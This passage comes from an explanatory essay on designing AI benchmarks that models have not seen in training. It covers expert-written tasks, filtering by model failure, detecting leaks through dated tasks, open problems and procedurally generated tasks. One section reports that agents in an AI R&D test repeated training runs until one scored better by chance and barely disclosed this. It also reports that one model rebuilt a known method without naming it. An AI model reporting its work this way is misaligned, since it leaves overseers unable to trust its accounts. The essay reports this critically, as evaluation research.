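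But people also reuse existing problems. Soohak has an easier companion, Soohak-Mini, with 702 problems. Its contributors often took a known olympiad problem, kept the central trick, and changed the numbers or the setting. Strong models could often solve these problems quickly, even when they were new. For the harder problems, many contributors started from specialised research papers. One said that in an earlier 2025 project, a single paper was sometimes enough to produce a hard problem. As models got better at searching, contributors increasingly had to combine ideas from several papers.

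Someone who writes a task may also not know what has already been published. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a math problem that no model had solved before. The problem came from FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems. The model apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI quoted in longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026).

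Some human authors also use AI. Son and colleagues banned several contributors who tried to submit questions written by a model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 unpublished physics problems, allowed AI assistance. Some of its contributors used AI to solve their own problems, so the problems may have leaked to an AI developer before the test began.

Checking that a second person can solve a task is easy for everyday questions but very hard for research problems, which may take days to solve. Son and colleagues sought independent solutions for only part of their collection, giving 79 problems to five teams of five people, including olympiad medallists and researchers with doctorates. The teams together solved 40 in 4.5 hours. They would probably have solved more with more time, but no second person has confirmed that the other 39 can be solved. Gemini 3 Pro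 solved 48 of the 79, so it solved at least eight problems that have no known human solver except their author.

### How organisers collect the tasks

Recruitment ranges from open calls to personal invitations. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects and reports nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. Soohak's organisers mostly wrote to mathematics departments and individual researchers. For Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025. Invitations make it easier to know who is writing, but they narrow the range of topics. Chandra and colleagues admit that their mix of physics problems partly reflects who the organisers knew.

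The instructions mainly concern the answer. Yang-Hui He, who was one of the thirty, recalls that every Tier 4 problem had to end in a single exact number of about 20 digits or more. Nobody can guess such a number, and a program can check it, so no mathematician has to read a proof. Humanity's Last Exam also called for short answers that experts would agree on, and it excluded questions that required proofs or explanations. These rules leave out much of what mathematicians do. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* points out that proofs, constructions and counterexamples would test large parts of higher mathematics better than numbers do.

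Organisers then try to check that a task is original. For Humanity's Last Exam, they looked for questions that models answered correctly with web search but not without it. People inspected each of these and removed the ones whose answers were easy to find online. Soohak's contributors signed a statement that they had written each problem themselves without AI. They also promised not to paste problems into public chatbots, and only two reviewers could see a submission before its author agreed to include it. Five students submitted 434 questions between them, mostly easy ones, so the organisers invited the students to the office to make sure that no model had written the questions.

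Reviewers usually check a task without solving it from scratch. Each question for Humanity's Last Exam got one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in the subject, then a second round of approval. But Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Soohak's two reviewers compared each author's answer with the answers of several models and wrote to the author when they disagreed, which led to 87 corrections. An outside organisation later examined a random sample and flagged about 5% of the items, some of them wrongly.

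Payment depends on how many tasks the organisers accept and how hard they are. Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Most accepted questions earned no money, but anyone who wrote one could become a co-author of the paper. Soohak paid between $36 and $3,623 per question from a pool of $260,000. A problem in its hard section often took a day or more to write. The whole project had about $550,000 in government funding, or roughly $480 for each of the 1,141 items in Soohak and Soohak-Mini.

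How people are paid also affects what they write. Soohak paid most for problems that strong models failed to solve. Original contest problems took a long time to write, and strong models usually solved them. Contributors found that questions built from research papers earned the higher rate more reliably. A designer who wants original puzzles would do better to pay for originality directly, even though it is harder to measure than whether models fail.

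The table compares the three largest of these efforts, using figures from Phan and colleagues, Son and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| | FrontierMath | Humanity's Last Exam | Soohak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4 | 2,500 public questions and a private set | 340 hard problems and 99 deliberately unsolvable ones |
| Subject | Mathematics | Over 100 subjects | Mathematics |
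| Human effort | Hours to days to solve a problem | Up to about 5 minutes to check a solution | Often a day or more to write a hard problem |
| Known faults | Errors in 42% of problems, now fixed or removed | Experts disagree with about 15% of answers | Errors in an estimated 5% at most |

Soohak's unsolvable problems make good use of failed submissions. Reviewers had rejected them because they contained contradictions or lacked an assumption, and a model earns the point only if it identifies the flaw. No model in the paper averaged above 50%.

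### FrontierMath, from 5% to 97.6%

According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 after working with more than 70 mathematicians. The best model at the time scored about 2%. OpenAI then announced its o3 model with a score of 25.2%, and it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see all of them and all the solutions except those to a held-out set of 50. Many contributors did not know about the sponsorship, which Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose. Most of the mathematicians had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In the comments on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded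 by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's staff said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and one reader replied that they should get the agreement in writing.

Outsiders can't check a verbal promise, but they can compare a model's scores on the problems that OpenAI has and those it doesn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* does this for GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate to graduate level, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems. The model solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. The standard error of that 10-point gap is about 7.5 points, so the gap could easily be chance, though a real advantage is also possible. On Tier 4, the model did worse on the problems that OpenAI had, solving 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never received.

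FrontierMath's Tier 4 consists of problems that a professional mathematician might work on or hand to a postdoc, and Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro then solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31% by January 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March. In May, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported 48% for a Google system of the same name, which had no limit on computation. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, so the system's developers never saw them.

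By the summer, Claude Fable had reached about 90%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, which noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives more exactly as 97.6%. A model would get that score by solving 40 of the 41 private problems then in the tier.

The tier had 41 private problems by then, down from 48, because many of the originals were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. In June, it corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong answer keys or unusable statements, a perfect solver would have scored only about 62% on the old version. The 48% from May was therefore closer to the highest possible score than it looked, and some of the jump to 90% probably came from repairing the questions. A designer who sees scores level off well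 below 100% should check the answer key before concluding that the remaining problems are too hard.

A leak is unlikely to explain the overall rise. Anthropic had no access to OpenAI's problems, yet its model, Claude Fable, still reached about 90%. The problems stayed private, and most were probably as new to the 2026 models as to those of 2025, but the newer models could solve them. Yang-Hui He concludes that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. That seems a little too broad, since Tier 4 includes only problems whose answer is a single exact value, but it fairly describes problems of that kind.

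### Using work that nobody has published

A designer can ask experts for work they have already done instead of asking them to invent something. Chandra and colleagues wanted physics problems with a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. They also asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon. This ruled out much of the best material, because physicists want to publish their important results. That left mostly variations on the contributors' recent papers, along with some calculations from research notes that nobody had bothered to publish.

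One such variation takes a published paper on a type of black hole in five-dimensional spacetime and has the model calculate a similar quantity in four dimensions. An author of the paper needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, another expert would have needed several days to find the paper, reconstruct the method and solve the new equations.

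GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without internet access it still got 92%. Since many problems need formulas from the literature, Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised large parts of it. The answers were new, but a strong model could often find them by adapting existing methods, and Chandra and colleagues say the problems don't require great originality. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models can carry out research calculations, but much weaker evidence that they can do original physics.

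OpenAI's GDPval (2025) applies the same idea to ordinary jobs. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks from their own work, and OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks and kept the rest private. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Tasks like these are new to models because the documents behind them were never published. But a person has to judge every result, so testing each new model costs money.

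### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Many organisers test each question on current models and keep it only if the models fail. For Humanity's Last Exam, the filter models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more for questions without images. All of them had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

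Google is similarly inviting the public to submit easy, everyday questions that today's models still get wrong, with entries open until December 15, 2026. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts, such as naming the colours of certain letters in a picture of a neon sign. The benchmark measures whether models answer them correctly every time.

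Rejecting problems that models can already solve keeps human reviewers from wasting time on questions that are too easy, and it leaves room for models to improve on the new benchmark. TheoPhysEval did not reject such problems, and the best model nearly saturated it when it was released.

But the filter also collects mistakes. If a question has the wrong answer in its key, a model that solves it correctly appears to fail, and the question survives. Suppose a fraction f of the submissions have a wrong key, the filter models solve a fraction s of the sound questions, and they never happen to give the wrong answer in the key. Then the share of faulty questions among the survivors is

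f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s)).

If 5% of submitted questions are faulty and the filter models solve half of the sound ones, about 10% of the remaining questions are faulty. That share rises to 21% if the models solve 80% of the sound questions, and to 51% if they solve 95%. Human reviewers have to remove the faulty questions, which gets harder as the filter models improve because fewer sound questions remain.

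Wrong answers can remain in a benchmark even after its questions are reviewed. In a final audit of 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, even after the authors had a chance to reply. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single reviewer's disagreement counted. Phan and colleagues note that some questions rely on an old paper or laboratory experience that may be unfamiliar to a reviewer, so not every disagreement means the answer is wrong. Still, a model that scores above 85% on such a benchmark may have matched some wrong answers.

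Chance also affects which questions pass selection. A model that would solve a question half the time may fail it on the one attempt used for selection. This partly explains why o1 scored 8% on the finished exam, although it had failed nearly all of the questions during selection. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that a small rise from a very low score may not indicate progress.

Filtering also skews comparisons between models, because it selects questions that the filter models get wrong. On Soohak's hard section, Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.4% and the best open-weight model, Kimi 2.5, scored 13.9%. Son and colleagues suggest that open-weight models cope less well with unpublished mathematics. But their submission system only accepted problems that several large open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-235B, failed to solve, and Gemini was not one of the filters. On Soohak-Mini,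 where the filters were smaller models, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models was only 6 points. The wider gap on the hard section may be partly due to the harder problems, but it is almost certainly partly due to the filter as well. Kimi was not among the filters that the paper names, though it may share weaknesses with them.

Selection also changes what a score means. A model that gets 40% on everyday questions chosen because earlier models failed them doesn't necessarily fail 60% of everyday questions in general. A designer who wants to estimate how often models fail needs questions that nobody chose for their difficulty. One solution is to keep a random sample of all the sound submissions, including those that models solved, and report the score on that sample separately. If the designer also wants a harder set, it helps to run each filter model several times, to use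 filter models that won't appear in the final ranking, and to have people solve a sample of the surviving questions in full. Having people solve them costs the most, but a five-minute check per question is not enough to find a wrong answer that the question's author missed.

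## Using recent events and unsolved problems

Benchmark designers don't have to invent every task, because new bug reports, contest problems and research results appear regularly. If a task and its answer appeared only after a model's training cut-off, the model cannot have trained on them. Unsolved problems offer a stronger guarantee, since nobody has the answer yet. However, recent tasks stay new only until the next models arrive, and answers to unsolved problems are hard to score.

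### Turning a stream of new tasks into a benchmark

*SWE-rebench* tests models on recent bug reports in the same way that SWE-bench Verified tests them on old ones. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) collect the tasks almost without human help. They started with about 450,000 code changes, each linked to a report of a bug or a missing feature, from more than 30,000 open-source projects. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it and it resolved a single report, affected no more than 15 files, and came with new or modified tests. They split each of the roughly 153,400 remaining changes into the repair, which serves as the reference solution, and the tests.

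Badertdinov and colleagues also needed to run each project's code. A language model read the project's files and wrote up to three sets of installation instructions, which produced at least one working task in 31% of the projects. They then ran the tests with and without the repair. They kept a task if at least one test failed before the repair and the repair fixed every failing test without breaking the others. This produced 21,336 tasks, of which 294 went into the benchmark.

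The weak point of this pipeline is that no person reads each task. For SWE-bench Verified, people had judged whether each report was clear and each test fair, so Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to imitate those judgments. On 413 examples kept back from training, the model agreed with people about clarity 79% of the time. Always giving the more common verdict would have been right 80% of the time, so the clarity label adds very little. The model did somewhat better than this baseline on test fairness, at 67% against 56%. Some tasks are probably impossible to solve as written, and Badertdinov and colleagues warn that this can lower scores.

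The pipeline records when each report appeared and compares that date with each model's release date. The public ranking marks a score as possibly contaminated if it includes reports from before the model's release. Using the release date is cautious, since a model's training data usually ends months earlier.

A fair comparison of two models needs tasks that are newer than both cut-offs. If one cut-off is in March and the other in September, only tasks from October onwards count. A designer who runs the comparison in early December has about two months of material, and the next model release will shorten that window with a later cut-off.

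Mathematics contests supply fewer tasks, but their organisers have already checked them. *MathArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 162 problems from seven competitions and tested models as soon as each competition published its problems. It also reports strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, an older contest that many developers were still using as a test.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena has since developed. The staff add a new problem every week from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The site keeps its answers secret, so the staff submit each model's answer by hand to check it. They also produce a new set of questions every month from the abstracts of recent research papers. A language model drafts each question and checks that it is clear, self-contained and impossible to derive from earlier work, and then a person reviews it. The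 answers are in public papers, so the models being tested may not search the web.

Fresh problems have not kept MathArena hard. The best model's average across the benchmark rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on two high-school contests from February 2026 and 74% on the questions from research papers. LLM Reference, a score-tracking website, lists results of about 91% on the June 2026 set of those questions. MathArena's staff therefore retire sets that no longer separate the best models, and have added different kinds of task. In one, they alter a theorem from a recent paper to make it false and ask the model to prove it. GPT-5.5 avoided the trap 72% of the time, compared with 38% for the next best model.

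Small sets also make scores uncertain. The AIME contest has 30 problems, and MathArena runs each model on them four times. It calculates the margin of error as if all 120 answers were independent, which gives about ±7 points for a model that scores 80%. That margin is reasonable for the model's accuracy on those particular problems, but the margin for contest problems in general could be as wide as ±14 points, because the sample contains only 30 problems.

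Some designers test models without questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well a model can compress text published after its training cut-off. The better a model predicts the next words, the less space it needs to store a text, so the test needs no answer key.

### When the cut-off date is wrong

All of this depends on knowing when a model's training data ends. Developers usually publish a date, but it is approximate, and later stages of training can add newer material. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a 2026 blog post, estimates the dates by giving models multiple-choice questions about events on particular days and finding the point at which their errors increase. The results suggest that the Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards share data that ends around late December 2025, and that pretraining for GPT-5.6 finished around late February 2026. These are rough estimates,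 but a designer can use the same method to check a published date.

Mistakes about dates can invalidate a test. The forum post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test built on recent papers. A reader pointed out that the papers predated most of the models' training cut-offs, and the post's author agreed that its dates were wrong. It is safer to use sources that appeared at least a few months after the published cut-off, and to ask the model about each source before using it.

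### Plotting scores against dates

Dated tasks can also help detect a leak. A tester plots a model's score against the dates of the tasks and looks for a drop at the training cut-off. The clearest example comes from LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems, each labelled with the date it first appeared in a contest. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) compared scores on problems from the 160 days before and after each of six dates. They measured each model against newer models with much later cut-offs, so that changes in the problems' difficulty would largely cancel out. GPT-4o lost 9 points at its cut-off, October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 9.5 at its cut-off, April 2024. Neither had a statistically significant drop at any of the other five dates. Harder contests are an unlikely explanation, because they would have affected both models at the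 same time.

Without such a comparison, changes in difficulty can hide a leak or look like one. Suppose a model would solve 60% of the problems from before its cut-off if it had not seen them, but a leak raises this to 68%. If the problems after the cut-off are easier, the model may solve 68% of those too, and the plot will be flat. If they are harder, the score will fall even without a leak.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared three models' performance on older and newer problems from several olympiads. All three did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In some of the other contests, the difference was inconsistent or reversed, which the paper links to variations in difficulty.

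Four of the models in SWE-rebench's first results came out before 2025, so they could not have seen its tasks from January 2025 or from March and April. All four scored slightly higher in the later period, which suggests that the later tasks were a little easier. GPT-4.1 went from 31.1% to 26.7%, the only clear fall among the 13 entries in the comparison. This could easily be chance, though it could also mean that GPT-4.1 had seen some of the January tasks. The published percentages imply only 117 tasks in January and 105 in the later period, so the difference has a standard error of about 5 points.

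### Recent knowledge looks like a leak

A model can do worse on later forecasting questions without having seen the answers to earlier ones, because its knowledge becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark that draws on prediction markets. Every question was settled at least 30 days after the model's cut-off, so no model could have known the outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, so an auditor who treated a drop in accuracy as evidence that a model had seen the answers would have wrongly flagged all four.

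Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and dates alone cannot separate a leak from this effect, however many questions the tester adds. The tester also needs outside information. The tester can look only for a sudden change at a known cut-off, since genuine ability should fade gradually, or subtract the change in a second model that hasn't seen the questions but whose knowledge ages in the same way. The second model must be a good match. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leak when they checked Qwen3.5 against GPT-5, but the estimated leak was much larger when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, because a weak model gains little from recent knowledge.

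Even a vague trace of the outcome can distort a forecasting score. Take the earlier question of whether a court will hold the cold store's owner liable for the spoiled stock. Testers often score forecasts by their squared error, called the Brier score, where 0 is perfect. If a model honestly gives a 40% chance and the court does hold the owner liable, the error is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. Now suppose the training data includes an article from after the question was asked, which says that the owner's insurer has set money aside. If this moves the forecast to 70%, halfway to certainty, the error falls to 0.09. In general, if leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the true outcome, it removes a fraction

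w(2 − w)

of the squared error. Moving halfway therefore removes three quarters of it.

Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents included the outcomes, and its average error was lower than the other's by about 0.01 after one document per question and by 0.063 after 64. The formula predicted the size of the effect fairly well, except on the questions that were hardest for the model, where it overestimated the effect.

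They then looked for leaks in four commercial and open models by comparing them with models from other developers. None showed a significant drop at its own cut-off, although the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. A closer comparison, using forecasts that two related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes existed, did find a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cut-off. Collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist is also the surest way to avoid the problem, but the tester may have to wait months for the results.

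### What it means when there is no drop

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test of Time* why a flat plot does not prove that a benchmark is clean. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from them into problems that took at least five steps to solve. After filtering and a human check, they had 1,643 questions, spread evenly over the 26 months. They gave these to eight models with different cut-offs.

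On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cut-offs, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.8. Zhang, Dev and colleagues can't fully explain the rise, but suggest that the later papers may have contained more trivial results and so produced easier questions.

They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same kind of papers, and this time scores mostly fell after the cut-off. With another model as the judge, scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three older models and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three newer ones. On a different measure of accuracy, the score of one newer model rose slightly. When o4-mini rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same program would still solve them, the drop after the cut-off largely disappeared for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

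So the same material can produce a drop or no drop, depending on how the designer words the questions. To find out why, the researchers took a small sample of 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 78% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 18% of the questions written by o4-mini.

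One reassuring explanation for a flat plot is that the questions differ enough from their sources that the model has to work out the answers even though it has read the papers. But easier questions after the cut-off could also have offset the benefit of a leak before it, or the cut-off could have been dated wrongly, so that the leak helped on both sides. Zhang, Dev and colleagues say explicitly that the lack of a drop doesn't show there was no contamination. Singh's experiment with private facts is another reason for caution, because most of the benefit of exposure remained after paraphrasing. A designer who uses recent papers should still keep to those published after the cut-off, even if older ones appear to give the same scores.

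### A task that models already knew by the time the results came out

Recent research can also supply much larger tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which AI agents had to invent a new method for training AI. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers published in January 2026. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of processor time each, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

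GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that SDPO had brought, while Claude Fable 5 failed to improve on the existing method. Sol's figure rises to 35% on a more generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied techniques that were already available. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. They hardly mentioned this in their reports, so Epoch AI's researchers had to check every claim.

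By the time the results were ready, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never named the method in its report, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model fully matched the original paper. Their scores are some evidence of how well models carry out a known idea, but not of whether they could have invented it.

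The task had lasted less than nine months. The dates are close even for GPT-5.6 Sol because, by the blog's estimate, its pretraining ended a few weeks after the paper appeared. Owen and Bye treat the method as unknown to Sol, and Sol's poor result is consistent with that, but the publication date alone doesn't establish it. Epoch AI will need a newer paper to repeat the test on newer models. Finding one is harder than finding another contest problem, because the paper must report an improvement of similar difficulty for the scores to be comparable.

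### Using problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem has no reference solution, so the designer needs another way to check an answer. The best problems for this purpose are hard to solve but easy to check.

Several solutions from 2026 were checked in very different ways. When an OpenAI model disproved the 1946 conjecture about points one unit apart, nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, as The Decoder reported in May in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Such checking is reliable but far too slow for a benchmark that many models will take. By July, another model, Fable, had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify, though very unlikely to turn up in a blind search. In November,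 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof was 17 million lines long, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Lean can also verify answers in an ordinary benchmark. MathArena has a set of 41 theorems from recent papers that models must prove in Lean. A model translates each theorem into Lean, a person checks the translation, and a separate program checks that the answer proves the original statement and not an altered one. In spring 2026, the best model proved 17% of them. People had already proved these theorems on paper, so a failure is evidence of a limit in the model.

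A failure on an unsolved problem is much less informative. The problem may be slightly too hard for the model, far beyond what anyone can do now, or impossible to settle. A success does not always show great ability either. Some problems have defeated generations of experts, but others are open only because few people have tried them. An obscure problem may need only a small change to a known method, in which case it is not very novel in the sense used here. A designer can record how long each problem has been open and how many specialists have worked on it, but this is a rough guide to difficulty.

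Open problems are usually scored all or nothing, so a short list of them is a poor way to compare models. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 20 problems will solve none of them 67% of the time, and a model with a 4% chance on each will still solve none 44% of the time. Nearly every model would have scored zero on such a benchmark when models could solve almost no open problems.

*Beyond Benchmarks* notes that more and more benchmarks include open problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a clear change in the pace of mathematical discovery. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* mentions GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions to several problems posed by Erdős, and the dispute over whether such results are new knowledge or a recombination of old ideas. That dispute matters less to a benchmark designer than the fact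 that the model could not have copied an answer if nobody had already published one.

News that a model has solved an open problem shows that it can solve some such problems, but not what share of them, because the news leaves out failed attempts. To get a score that can be compared with another model's, a designer has to choose the problems and the computing budget in advance and count every failure. Otherwise a company that tries a thousand problems and announces five solutions may look better than one that tries ten and solves four.

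Benchmarks can avoid all-or-nothing scoring by using problems that allow partial success, such as improving the best known bound on a quantity or making a program run faster. Epoch AI's test, for example, could give credit for achieving 15% of SDPO's gain. Scoring such problems depends on careful measurement, as the repeated training runs in that test showed. AI may also affect progress on these problems differently than on all-or-nothing ones. METR examined seven long-running records of improvements to algorithms, including the chess program Stockfish and the training of small neural networks, and found no clear acceleration in any of them by August 2026.

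Once someone publishes a solution to an unsolved problem, later models will train on the answer. Few mathematicians or companies would agree to keep an important result secret, and if the list of problems is public, someone outside the test may solve one first. When a solution is published, the designer can record the date and treat the problem as an ordinary dated task from then on. It remains usable for models with earlier training cut-offs, as long as they have no web access, but each new generation of models will need replacements that are still open.

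## Generating fresh versions of a task by program

A program can replace used tasks much faster than people, contests or bug reports can. In procedural generation, a designer writes a program that produces task instances and their answers from random settings. Each test can then use instances that nobody has seen. But the program varies only what its author chose to vary, so millions of instances may include very few different problems.

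### Building a generator

In a small scheduling task, an engineer starts work at 09:00 and has three repairs to do, one after another. They take one, two and three hours, and each has a deadline. The task is to find the order that gets all of them done on time.

The designer writes a template, which is the text of the task with gaps in it. Here the gaps are the names of the three sites, the starting time and the deadlines. Each deadline is a whole number of hours after the start, from one to six. The program fills the gaps at random. Its choices all follow from one starting number, called the seed, so the designer can reuse a seed to give several models the same test.

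Suppose the program draws these settings: Northgate takes one hour and is due by 13:00, Millbrook takes two hours and is due by 15:00, and Harbour takes three hours and is due by 12:00. A solver, the part of the program that finds the answer, tries all six orders. Harbour must come first because it needs all the time until 12:00. If Northgate comes next, it finishes at 13:00 and Millbrook at 15:00, both on time. If Millbrook comes next, Northgate finishes two hours late. Only one order works, so the program can store it as the reference solution.

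Of the 216 possible combinations of deadlines, the program rejects 167 because no order meets them and 27 because several orders do. The remaining 22 have exactly one answer.

The designer should also look for shortcuts. In six of the 22, the answer is to do the shortest repair first and the longest last. A model that always gave this answer would score 27%, while random guessing among the six orders would score 17%. To prevent this, the program can first pick the correct order, with each of the six equally likely, and then draw deadlines that lead to it.

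Next, the designer sets the difficulty, for example through the number of repairs. Three repairs can be done in 6 orders, six repairs in 720, and ten repairs in about 3.6 million, but a large number of orders makes a task hard only for a solver that tries them all. It is safer to measure difficulty by giving people or models a sample of tasks from each setting and counting how many they solve. After that, the designer only has to choose a new seed for each test.

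### Counting instances and counting problems

Suppose the program has 50 site names and eight starting times, and can list the three repairs in any order. Each of the 22 problems then has 50 × 49 × 48 × 8 × 6 versions, or about 5.6 million. That makes about 124 million instances in total, but still only 22 different problems, because the names, the starting time and the order of the list don't affect the reasoning.

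Even 22 is too high a count, because one rule solves them all. If some order meets every deadline, then doing the repairs from earliest deadline to latest does too. A model that applies this rule can ignore how long the repairs take. Going from three repairs to ten gives it a longer list to sort but doesn't require a different method.

Sorting by deadline can fail when a repair has to wait for a part. Suppose the Northgate repair needs a part that arrives at 11:00, and the deadlines are 12:00 for Northgate, 15:00 for Harbour and 16:00 for Millbrook. Sorting by deadline puts Northgate first, so the engineer waits two hours for the part and finishes Millbrook an hour late. The right order is Millbrook, Northgate, Harbour. Adding the late part therefore creates a new family, meaning a group of tasks that need a different method, whereas changing a deadline only creates a new instance.

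Published counts of task instances often include the same task more than once. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 10^18 instances for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Its program uses 3 to 12 discs, random starting positions and letters as names for the pegs. For a fixed target, there are only 797,148 legal starting positions. Naming the pegs multiplies this by 15,600 without changing the puzzle, which still gives only about 12 billion instances. The rest seem to come from counting random seeds, although two seeds can produce the same puzzle.

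### Changing names and numbers

The mildest kind of variation keeps a question's wording and method. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates in which the names and numbers could vary. They added conditions, such as divisibility, to ensure that the answers were whole numbers. They checked that the original numbers still gave the original answer and read ten samples from each template. They then generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on the 50 sets of 100 questions.

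Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the spread of scores as a sign of fragile reasoning, but it is weak evidence by itself. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, while a model with an 80% chance of solving each question would typically show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets.

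Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried changes that went beyond names and numbers. Accuracy fell as they added conditions to a question, such as a further discount on a long phone call, and fell much more when they added an irrelevant remark. In a question about picking kiwis, they mentioned that five of the fruits were smaller than average, and many models subtracted five. They concluded that the models of the time were matching patterns from their training and not really reasoning.

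The evidence from the changed names and numbers was weaker than it seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. A model that fails one version of a question is likely to fail others, so fifty versions don't provide fifty independent pieces of evidence. The researchers therefore gave each template its own level of difficulty in their analysis, and found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Only two models had results for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than reliance on learned patterns.

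*From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, still scored lower on the GSM-Symbolic variants than on GSM8K. After ordinary training on worked solutions, the models solved 69% to 71% of the GSM-Symbolic questions. Training that focused on how the quantities in a question relate to each other raised this to between 78% and 80%.

Stronger models handle altered problems much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Changes to format and wording had little effect on the stronger models, and only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the problems contained distracting material. Changing names and numbers is still an easy way to check whether a model has memorised particular answers, but it no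 longer makes grade-school math difficult for a strong model.

### Disguising a language

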